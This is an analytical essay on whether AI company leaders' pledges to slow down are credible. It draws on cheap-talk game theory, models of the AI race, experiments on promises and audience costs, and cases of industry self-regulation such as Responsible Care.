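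*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to keep it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will slow down" is neither. In the assurance game it is self-committing, because a company that expects its rival to slow gets 4 by slowing too and only 3 by racing. But it isn't self-signaling because, as Aumann pointed out, a company that plans to race also wants its rival to believe the promise.

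Farrell and Rabin accepted that the objection had force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the players coordinate. One reason is that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less than game theory implies they should.

Another reason comes from price-fixing. Suppose one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." This isn't self-signaling either, since a firm that plans to cheat also profits when its competitor cuts output. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking this way about prices, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the law. There would be little reason to discourage such talk if it never worked. The comparison with AI is close because "we'll slow down if you do" is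 also an offer to restrict output together.

They added in a footnote that an invitation to cooperate becomes self-signaling if cheats end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In a race of ten rounds, for example, a company that never proposes a slowdown gets 1 each round, or 10 in total. A company that proposes one and cheats gets 3 in the first round. If its rival then goes back to racing, the cheat gets 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 12, so the false promise leaves it better off. But if angry regulators and departing staff reduce those nine payoffs to 0.7 each, the total is 9.3, and the company would have done better not to propose a slowdown.

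A company with the payoffs in the second table does better by keeping its promise if it expects to be believed. Aumann's lie makes sense for a company that doubts its promise will work, or for one whose real payoffs are those in the first table, a prisoner's dilemma. A listener should usually worry most that the speaker is in a prisoner's dilemma and pretending otherwise.

If both kinds of company make the promise, B can't use it to tell them apart, but it may still change what B does. Suppose each company thinks there's a 60 percent chance that the other has assurance-game payoffs. That is enough trust for two companies with those payoffs to slow down together, but without any talk each might race because it expects the other to. Exchanging promises can lead both to slow down instead. If each puts the chance at only 30 percent, they will race whatever they say to each other.

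### What a conditional pledge costs

The expected cost of a conditional pledge is the chance that its condition is met multiplied by the cost of performing it.

Suppose an insincere company would lose 40 by slowing down with its rivals and, as before, would gain 10 from being believed. If the condition has a 1 percent chance of being met, the company loses 0.4 on average by pledging, so the pledge is worth making. At 50 percent, the average loss is 20, which exceeds the benefit. The company stops making the pledge once the chance exceeds 25 percent. A sincere company might lose only 5 by slowing down, because it values the extra time for safety work, so even at 50 percent its average loss is just 2.5. A conditional pledge can therefore distinguish the two companies, but only if the condition has a high enough chance of being met.

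The insincere company can also break the pledge once the condition is met. With a 0.5 chance of detection and a penalty of 30, breaking it carries an expected penalty of 15, much less than the 40 the company would lose by keeping it. The pledge would then deter an insincere company from making it only if the condition were more than two-thirds likely to be met.

A leader who offers to pause "if every company and country joined" is very unlikely to have to do it. The chance can't be higher than the chance that the most reluctant participant joins. If ten participants decided independently and each had an 80 percent chance of joining, all ten would join 11 percent of the time. If each had a 50 percent chance, all ten would join about once in a thousand times. These figures are too low if participants influence each other, since a deal between the United States and China could bring in many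 others at once. If a company would lose 1,000 by pausing and the chance of having to pause is one in a thousand, the expected loss from the offer is only 1. This is why Hassabis risked almost nothing by saying "I think so" at Davos.

He may still have been sincere. A sincere leader may also insist on universal participation, because a single holdout could take the lead and make the pause pointless. Since sincere and insincere leaders would give the same answer, it is very weak evidence either way. It is more useful to ask what the easiest condition is that the leader would accept. For example, would he pause for three months if only his three largest American competitors did? The easier the condition is to meet, the costlier the pledge, so insincere leaders should stop agreeing sooner than sincere ones.

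Conditional pledges can also deadlock. If A and B each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their word without ever slowing down. The pledges need a trigger that comes before the slowdown. For example, A could promise to stop training larger models on March 1 if B and C have signed the same promise by February 1.

That promise names the rivals and the date, which makes it much easier to test than "if our rivals slow down". A leader who hasn't named the rivals can always point to another laboratory that is still racing. But the promise also needs someone to check that the companies have stopped. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a proposal in which an outside auditor would determine whether the condition for a pause had been met. Each developer would sign a separate agreement with the same auditor, who would test all of their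 frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A developer would pause certain research if its own model failed the tests or if the auditor reported that another developer's model had failed.

The same analysis warns that this arrangement might function as a coordinated restraint on output, because one firm's failed test would reduce another firm's production. The more precisely a company ties its pause to a named rival's, the more the pledge resembles the deals that antitrust law forbids. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law, so leaders have an honest reason to ask governments for a slowdown instead of arranging one among themselves. This reason does not help a leader who opposes a law requiring everyone to pause.

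### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Heads of AI companies usually speak to several audiences at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who don't. Each listener chooses an action and wants it to fit the truth. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's action.

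A speaker can tell each listener something different in private, but all of them hear the same public statement, so only the speaker's total gain across listeners matters. The invented numbers below are for a company that is either willing or unwilling to accept binding limits. Each number is the company's gain when a listener believes the truth about its willingness instead of the opposite.

| Listener | If the company is willing | If the company is unwilling |
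| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | +3 | −3 |
| Investors | −2 | +4 |
| Both together, in public | +1 | +1 |

Regulators here go easier on a company that is willing to slow down, so an unwilling company wants to seem willing. Investors pay more for a company that will resist limits, so a willing company wants to seem unwilling. In private, the company would tell regulators that it was willing and investors that it wasn't, whatever the truth, so neither should believe it. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so the two temptations offset each other and the company does best by telling the truth, whether or not it is willing. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

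A second listener can also make a speaker less honest. A company might want regulators to know how dangerous its next model is, so that the rules fit the danger. If it gains 2 by telling them the truth, whether the model is dangerous or safe, it will be honest with them in private. But if it would lose 5 from investors' reaction to news of a dangerous model, admitting the danger in public would leave it 3 worse off, so it will play the danger down. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If it would lose only 1, it would still tell the truth in public, and investors would learn something the company would have hidden if it were speaking to them alone.

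Adding recruits or rivals to the public audience can undo the mutual discipline in the table. Recruits who care about safety prefer a company that is willing to slow down, so an unwilling one gains by misleading them. An unwilling company also gains if its rivals expect it to slow down and do so themselves, as in Aumann's objection. Suppose that telling the truth to either group lowers an unwilling company's payoff by 2. Its gain from public honesty then falls from +1 to −1, so it will claim to be willing, and the public statement becomes uninformative.

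In this example only investors give an unwilling company a reason to admit that it is unwilling. A listener should therefore ask whether a statement would worry investors who took it seriously. A promise to pause if the whole world does wouldn't worry them much, since they don't expect it to happen. An unlikely condition thus makes a pledge cheap to perform and also removes the investors' check on it. A promise to hold back a named product next quarter would worry them a great deal. (Some investors might welcome it, for instance if they feared lawsuits, and their presence would then do less to keep the company honest.)

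Rivals might also be more candid with each other in private. Farrell and Gibbons mention summit meetings, where public negotiations could produce only "vacuous posturing". Two chief executives speaking on stage at Davos have a similar problem, but meeting privately to agree on how fast to develop their products would raise antitrust issues.

### When a statement is a reputational hedge

The company in the table gets 1 if it tells the truth in public, whether it is willing or not. It may do better by being vague. Suppose that after a vague statement, everyone thinks there's a 50 percent chance that the company is willing. Regulators are lenient with it if they put the chance above 40 percent, and investors mark down its shares only if they put it above 60 percent. Regulators then treat the company as willing while investors treat it as unwilling. If it is willing, it gets 3 instead of 1 because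 investors don't mark down its shares. If it is unwilling, it gets 4 because regulators are lenient.

Both audiences are being rational. They hold the same belief but worry about different mistakes. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay at the firm if they think they have an even chance of getting it, so the boss keeps both by not telling them who will be promoted.

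A statement is then a reputational hedge if it leaves each audience acting on whichever belief suits the speaker, so that he does better than he would with any plain answer. The audiences can also be separated in time. Suppose a leader's warning about the race would improve his standing by 6 after a disaster and change nothing otherwise. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the warning is worth an expected 0.6 to him, whether or not he would ever accept limits on his company.

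Sincere leaders also gain from hedging, so vagueness doesn't prove bad faith, but they lose less by speaking plainly. If the willing company says plainly in public that it will accept limits, its payoff falls from 3 to 1. If the unwilling company says the same and everyone believes it, regulators still go easy on it, but investors mark down its shares and its payoff falls from 4 to 0. The willing company therefore loses 2 and the unwilling one loses 4, so if being identified as willing brings a further benefit worth between 2 and 4, only the willing company will speak plainly. Pressing a leader to name the rivals, the date and who would check compliance is useful partly because his answer may upset one of the audiences that his vagueness had satisfied.

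### What models of the race add

The payoff tables assume that racing is tempting but don't explain why. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

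If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one 80 percent of the time. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. So friendly words between rivals could make the race safer if they reduced how much each minded losing to the other.

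More information makes this race more dangerous, raising the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent once the two teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, for instance, a leading team that sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. This result doesn't count against inspecting companies that have promised to slow down, because the information here concerns how strong each team is, and the teams make no promises that anyone could check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, but they don't model whether the teams would keep them.

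Companies may keep racing even if they all fear disaster. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which a disaster hurts the company that deploys first and the one that follows equally. Suppose the technology has an 80 percent chance of working safely, in which case the leader takes three-quarters of a prize worth 4 and the follower takes a quarter. Otherwise, a disaster costs each company 10. Going first costs 1 either way. On average, the leader then loses 0.6 and the follower loses 1.2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. The expected damage from a disaster is 2 for either company, so it doesn't affect that preference. The head of either company could therefore sincerely believe that the race was a terrible idea and still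 try to win it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition. In its model, removing competition between laboratories closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and full coordination. That supports leaders who blame competition, but the figure depends on how strongly laboratories are assumed to respond to it. The strength of that response is set so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research.

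*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explicitly models conditional promises. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below a third, both developers do better on average by skipping precautions. If it is above about 78 percent, self-interest leads both to take them. Between those levels, both would do better if they both took precautions, but competition leads them to skip them.

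Before racing, the developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses can race without penalty. If a developer accepts and then cheats, either an outside institution or its partner slows it down, and a partner that does this loses some speed too. Simulated developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is a version of "we'll slow down if our rivals do" with a penalty for cheating. A developer using it joins the agreement, races if the other developer doesn't join, and otherwise keeps the agreement and punishes the other developer for breaking it.

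The penalty matters a great deal, because developers that joined the agreement and ignored it began to survive when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Developers in the model also see every breach. Joining is voluntary, but a developer that joins can't escape the penalty by changing its mind. Han and colleagues count a disaster only as a loss to the developer that took the risk. Their conclusion that risk-taking is desirable when the chance of disaster is below a third would be hard to defend if the disaster also hurt bystanders.

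Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when companies could slow down without any government. In their model, two companies can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. In one example, two tied companies earn 0.400 each, in the model's units, if they keep pace with safety, and 0.345 each if both race. A company with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.340. Slowing down together therefore raises a company's value by 16 percent, while trying it alone against a rival that keeps racing lowers it by about 1.5 percent. The parameters are only illustrative, but the example shows that a company that says "we can't slow down alone" may be avoiding quite a small loss.

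In that example racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game. If the danger were low enough, only racing would be stable, and if it were high enough, universal racing would no longer be. Companies can sustain pacing if each promises to keep to the agreed speed as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach. But the threat works less well if companies can hide their progress. A company might race ahead with an internal model while releasing public models that made it look restrained, and by the time its rival noticed, it would have a lasting lead. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if rivals notice a breach soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company. An offer to slow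 down is more valuable to a rival if it comes with such access.

Trust matters as well as inspection. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which each company suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they could either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two companies that aren't of that type will almost certainly not race forever.

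Faster detection can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. If a company will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so each may keep developing in the hope of stopping second. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Companies in this model can't restart once they have stopped, which makes going first riskier than it would be in a real pause. But a leader who promises to stop as soon as he has proof that others have stopped may be describing this kind of waiting, and if every leader makes that promise, one of them still has to stop without that proof.

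## Experiments on cheap talk and costly signals

Aumann thought that a cheap-talk promise shouldn't change what anyone does in an assurance game, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would. In later experiments, students playing for small sums mostly behaved as Farrell and Rabin expected, provided that cheating didn't pay too well.

### Promises before a choice

Since the late 1950s, researchers have run experiments in which people talk before playing social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled more than 100 of these experiments and found that face-to-face discussion before a one-off choice raised the rate of cooperation by more than 45 percentage points on average. Written messages help much less. Public remarks by AI leaders are closer to written messages, so the figure probably overstates their effect.

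An average like this also doesn't show how much the results depend on the payoffs. Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, for ten rounds with anonymous partners. In each round, both players chose between a safe option and a joint one. In one version, they got 90 pesetas each (about 60 cents) if both chose the joint option and 70 each if both played safe. If they chose differently, the one who played safe got 80 and the other got 10. The joint option therefore paid more on average only if the partner was more than about 86 percent likely to choose it too.

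Without messages, both players chose the joint option 13 percent of the time. When one player could first give the other a written note stating which option they intended to play, both chose the joint option 88 percent of the time. Senders promised the joint option in 114 of 120 pairings and kept the promise in 110. Hardly any senders lied, even though, as Aumann argued, a player who meant to play safe had a reason to.

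For another group, Charness changed only one payoff. A player who played safe while the partner chose the joint option now got 120 pesetas instead of 80, which turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Senders still promised the joint option 79 percent of the time but kept only 7 of those 71 promises. Senders who went on to choose the joint option had promised it 7 times out of 9, and those who didn't had promised it 64 times out of 81. Because these rates are nearly identical, the promise gave the partner almost no information about what the sender would do, which is almost perfect pooling. The partners seem to have realized this, because only 6 of the 71 who received the promise chose the joint option.

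An extra 40 pesetas (about 27 cents) for cheating was enough to make the same words worthless. Someone who hears an AI leader offer to slow down if rivals do should therefore focus less on the wording and more on what the company would earn by racing ahead of a rival that had slowed.

Timing made a difference too. Charness had some senders make their choice *before* writing the message, and told everyone so. In theory this shouldn't matter, but both players chose the joint option only 38 percent of the time. The six groups varied enormously. Two cooperated almost throughout, two soon gave up on the joint option, and two were still mixed at the end. With so few groups, a cautious statistical test couldn't distinguish these results from those without any messages. An AI leader who talks about slowing down after signing contracts for more computing power is in a somewhat similar position to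 these senders. (The comparison is loose, since a company can still decide what to do with the computers.)

An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness discusses, gave Aumann's objection more support. Both players sent messages, and a player who meant to play safe gained if the partner chose the joint option. When both had announced the joint option, players chose it only half the time. They chose it 96 percent of the time in a similar game where a player who meant to play safe gained nothing if the partner chose it. Charness reran the first game in Barcelona with only one player sending messages, on slips of paper, and both chose the joint option 84 percent of the time. So the difference between the two experiments may be partly due to how people communicated or who took part. The position of AI companies looks more like the first game as Clark, Kay and Sefton ran it, because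 several companies make the offer and each gains if a rival slows down alone.

### Promises and past behavior

A listener can also ignore what people promise and look at what they did last time. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the effects of messages and past actions. Each of its 13 sessions had 20 people, mainly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, who played three games for ten rounds each against changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message about what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what their partner had done with someone else in the previous round. A control group got neither.

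The table shows how often each kind of information matched what the player then did. In chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

| Game | Message matched the next action | Previous action matched the next action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance game | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% |

Messages predicted better than past actions only in the assurance game, where a player who refused to cooperate got 55 points whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to lie. A company that means to race does have a reason to lie, so the 89 percent figure shouldn't be very reassuring about AI.

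In the prisoner's dilemma, players kept about half of their promises to cooperate, far more than in Barcelona. One likely reason is that cheating a cooperative partner gained them only 10 points, compared with 30 in Charness's version.

These results also give real values for the ratio that determines how much a statement should change a listener's belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, 86 percent of the players who cooperated had promised to, as had 52 percent of those who didn't cooperate. The ratio is about 1.7, close to the 1.5 in the invented example of leaders who admit to competitive pressure. The ratio for having cooperated in the previous round was about 2.7. A listener who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a player would cooperate should have raised it to 41 percent after hearing the player promise to, or to 53 percent after seeing that the player had cooperated in the previous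 round.

Past actions predicted later ones about as well in sessions where nobody could see them as in sessions where others could, apparently because players were just fairly consistent. This supports Rosenstock's suggestion that outsiders should judge companies by their ordinary conduct.

*Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006) reports a later experiment in which receivers saw both the message and the previous action. The extra information didn't improve results overall and often made them worse. When the message and the past action agreed, players did at least as well as they had with one signal. When the two conflicted, players did about as badly as those who had received no information. So if an AI leader calls for restraint while the company's record suggests the opposite, rivals may be no better able to coordinate than if the leader had said nothing.

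In one version, receivers could also check whether the sender had lied to the previous partner, and senders became more truthful. A public record of which promises AI companies have kept might have a similar effect, provided their rivals and governments consult it.

### What audiences do when a leader backs down

The students in these games punished a cheat, if at all, by refusing to cooperate later, whereas onlookers impose audience costs. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, produced the first direct evidence of these costs with experiments inside opinion surveys. Americans read about a foreign country invading its neighbor. In one version, the US president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then didn't. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The penalty grew with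 the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports an experiment that Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran during the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down, so partisan loyalty didn't protect him.

It is less certain why respondents punished the president. Unlike the president who stays out, the one who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and broken his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two and found that people also punish leaders for making the threat. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much the public minds inconsistency. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, also argued that the earlier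 survey scenarios mixed several causes together, including a suspicion that the leader is incompetent.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, avoid part of this problem, and their scenario is also closer to a pledge to slow down. They surveyed 2,226 Americans online. In one scenario, a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. The table shows the share who approved.

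| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval after citing new information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | |
| We will intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| We will intervene | Intervened | 53% | |
| We will stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for not carrying out a threat and 12 for breaking a promise of restraint. A dislike of threats can't explain the 12-point loss, because in that case the president hadn't made one. This is fairly good evidence that people mind inconsistency itself, although some may have taken the reversal as a sign of incompetence.

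The last column suggests that public opinion may not hold AI companies to their word. Citing new information removed almost the whole penalty for breaking the promise of restraint, and a president who abandoned a *threat* for this reason was more popular than one who had never made it. New information arrives every week in AI, so a company that wants to abandon a promise to slow down can point to a rival's latest model, and that explanation may well be true.

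Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have penalized breaking the promise to stay out less because it came with no conditions, so they took it to mean "at this time". A chief executive who promises caution without giving a date would benefit from the same reading.

The comparison behind these figures also matters for companies. An employee who hates the race will be angry if the company speeds up, whether or not its leader had promised to slow down. Only the additional anger caused by the broken promise ties the leader's hands. Leaders must still weigh that anger against what they would lose by keeping the promise, and Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticized Tomz's study for omitting those losses. A president may prefer losing 16 points of approval to fighting a war. Similarly, a company may accept some bad publicity if pausing would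 mean losing its largest customers.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard went further in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). Drawing on historical crises, they argued that audience costs rarely matter, because leaders avoid clear commitments that would limit their choices, and because the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. A survey experiment can't test whether leaders avoid clear threats, since the researcher writes a threat that a real leader might have avoided.

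One reply to the historical argument is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid making threats they might not carry out, so historians will seldom see the penalty imposed even if it is large. The experiments establish that many people disapprove of a broken commitment, at least when they are given no reason for it, but not that this disapproval has often forced a leader to do something costly. Both sides of the argument imply that heads of AI companies who might want to back out of a commitment will speak vaguely.

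### Which costs listeners notice

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Quek in which senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers didn't find their threats any more credible, even though sinking costs was evidence of resolve.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon got a more encouraging result in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018). They presented members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and the Israeli public with a hypothetical crisis. Both groups judged a leader to be more resolved after either a hands-tying or a sunk-cost signal. How credible the politicians found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. If AI policy works the same way, an expensive delay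 by an AI company could seem credible to one regulator but not another, depending on what each already believed about the industry.

Takei and colleagues asked whether outsiders realize that a leader who backs down will lose approval at home. In October 2025, they told 1,404 Americans about a dispute over a US military base abroad. Some respondents read that the foreign leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing, while others read that the leader had made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. Before they learned how the dispute ended, reading about a threat also made them over 20 points more likely to expect an attack.

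So the respondents understood hands-tying well, but they may have applied it too broadly. They expected a dictator to lose about as much approval as an elected leader, and found both equally credible, although citizens have fewer ways to remove a dictator. Backing down may indeed do some dictators serious harm. But observers who don't ask how an audience could punish a leader might also believe that a public pledge binds an AI company, even when nobody with power over the company would mind if it broke the pledge.

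### From laboratory games to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company. In a closer test, everyone would read that a company had released a powerful model ahead of schedule. Some would also read that its chief executive had earlier promised to slow down, and another group would read about both the promise and a rival that had pulled ahead. If people react as they did to the president who went to war after promising not to, learning about the rival would remove most of the penalty for the broken promise.

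Participants in the laboratory earned very little, about $10 each in Charness's experiment and about $25 in Pittsburgh. Larger sums needn't make people less honest if the gains from cooperating grow along with the gains from cheating. But a company that expects a lasting lead to be worth far more than a shared slowdown has an incentive like that of the students who broke nine promises in ten.

Companies may also keep promises better than laboratory games suggest. The students met strangers for ten short rounds and could hardly build a reputation. The leading AI companies have dealt with the same few rivals for years, and Charness expected reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory. But the students' payoffs didn't change between the message and the choice, so the games can't show whether a company would keep its promise after pulling ahead.

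Promises in the laboratory were also unusually clear. Each player had two options, the message named one, and the partner soon knew whether the sender had chosen it. A chief executive's promise to be careful about the pace of development has none of these features, so it is probably less reliable than the laboratory results suggest.

Most participants were students or online survey respondents. The Knesset members were experienced decision-makers, but they judged signals rather than sent them. A chief executive has lawyers and communications staff to help choose words that will be hard to hold against the company later.

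The students in these games also had no shareholders. They kept what they won, and no one could overrule them between the promise and the choice, whereas a board can overrule a chief executive. The surveys leave out the step from disapproval to consequences, since telling a researcher that you disapprove takes a few seconds and does not by itself harm the leader.

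## When companies in other industries asked to be regulated

Some companies in older industries have asked governments for stricter rules, even though they also answer to shareholders. Several stood to gain from those rules, which makes their requests easier to believe but doesn't make the rules any better.

### Why a company might want a rule

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a dominant firm competing with many small ones. If a new product standard makes production more expensive for the small firms, they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does, even if it sells no more than before.

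Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1 percent price rise cuts total demand by 0.5 percent and leads the small firms to supply 1 percent more. By Salop and Scheffman's formula, the price then rises by half of any increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit. If a rule adds $10 to that cost, the price rises by $5, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule costs it less than $5 a unit. If such a firm asks for the rule, a regulator can believe that it wants the rule but can't conclude that the public would benefit.

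Companies may also restrain themselves to prevent a law from passing. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this using the fact that citizens have to campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and the campaign would take time and money worth 6. They would campaign, because they would come out 4 ahead. If the industry voluntarily does half of what the law would require, the law would add only 5, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The citizens get 5 instead of 4, and the companies avoid half the burden. In data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

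This kind of restraint is real, but a regulator should expect it to weaken when the threat weakens. The threat doesn't explain as well why a company would also ask for a law, unless that law would block a stricter one.

Self-regulation can also reveal that compliance is cheap. The Erb Institute's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green"?* quotes Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's warning that a company that does a lot voluntarily risks "becoming a target for stringent enforcement". *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) showed that some companies may want to reveal that compliance is cheap. In its model, a regulator would require a clean technology if it were cheap, but doesn't know whether it is. Two companies do know, and one can use the technology at lower cost than the other. That company can signal that the technology is cheap by adopting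 it before it is required, which economists call overcompliance.

The table gives yearly profits in one of Denicolò's examples, rescaled so that each company earns 100 while both use the dirty technology.

| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-placed company, while it alone is clean | 100 | 56 |
| Better-placed company, once a rule makes both clean | 156 | 127 |
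| Its rival, once a rule makes both clean | 25 | 14 |

The better-placed company gains from the rule in both columns, so it would ask for the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, and its request is cheap talk about costs. Adopting the technology early is better evidence, because it costs the company nothing if the technology is cheap and 44 a year if it is expensive. Once imposed, the rule would earn a bluffing company an extra 27 a year, so bluffing is profitable only if the company benefits from the rule for more than about 1.65 times as long as it waits for it. When the rule will last longer than that, a company that knows the technology is expensive will sometimes adopt it anyway, and the regulator may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

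The oil company Arco seems to have behaved this way in California. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state's air regulator to base its 1996 standards on it. The industry association strongly opposed the new rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Denicolò cites a study by Brown that found the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. Arco may therefore have gained at its rivals' expense, but it had still shown the regulator that a refiner could make the fuel.

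### Responsible Care

American chemical companies created a self-regulation program called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent over the decade. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the industry's trade association drafted the program around the time Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. The timing suggests that the industry was trying to head off a law, but Congress went on to require much the same accident planning.

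Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. No outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member, said the company believed in the program's goals but couldn't offer specifics about its compliance.

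King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counting 246 chemicals and giving the more toxic ones more weight. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The members, 130 firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox estimated how much each facility should emit given its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions differed from the estimate. They then compared how fast the scores of members and non-members improved.

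Members were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, largely because this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the program slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

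The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during those years. But after 1990 non-members began reducing their emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. A member could truthfully have boasted about the industry's progress even though the program had no visible effect on that member's own progress.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pointed out that companies choose whether to join the program. If the companies that found it hardest to clean up were the most likely to join, the program would look less effective than it was. They corrected for this, partly by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join, and followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants still didn't reduce their pollution relative to comparable nonmember plants, after adjusting for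 size. In several of the estimates, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent.

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on pollution on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. A likely reason is that the codes prescribed management practices rather than results, so an auditor could certify a plant whose pollution hadn't fallen. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but this figure covers only members, so it can't show whether membership helped.

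Nuclear power companies had more success with a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It twice showed its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's power may not explain all of the difference. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders, but warned that they had studied a single case.

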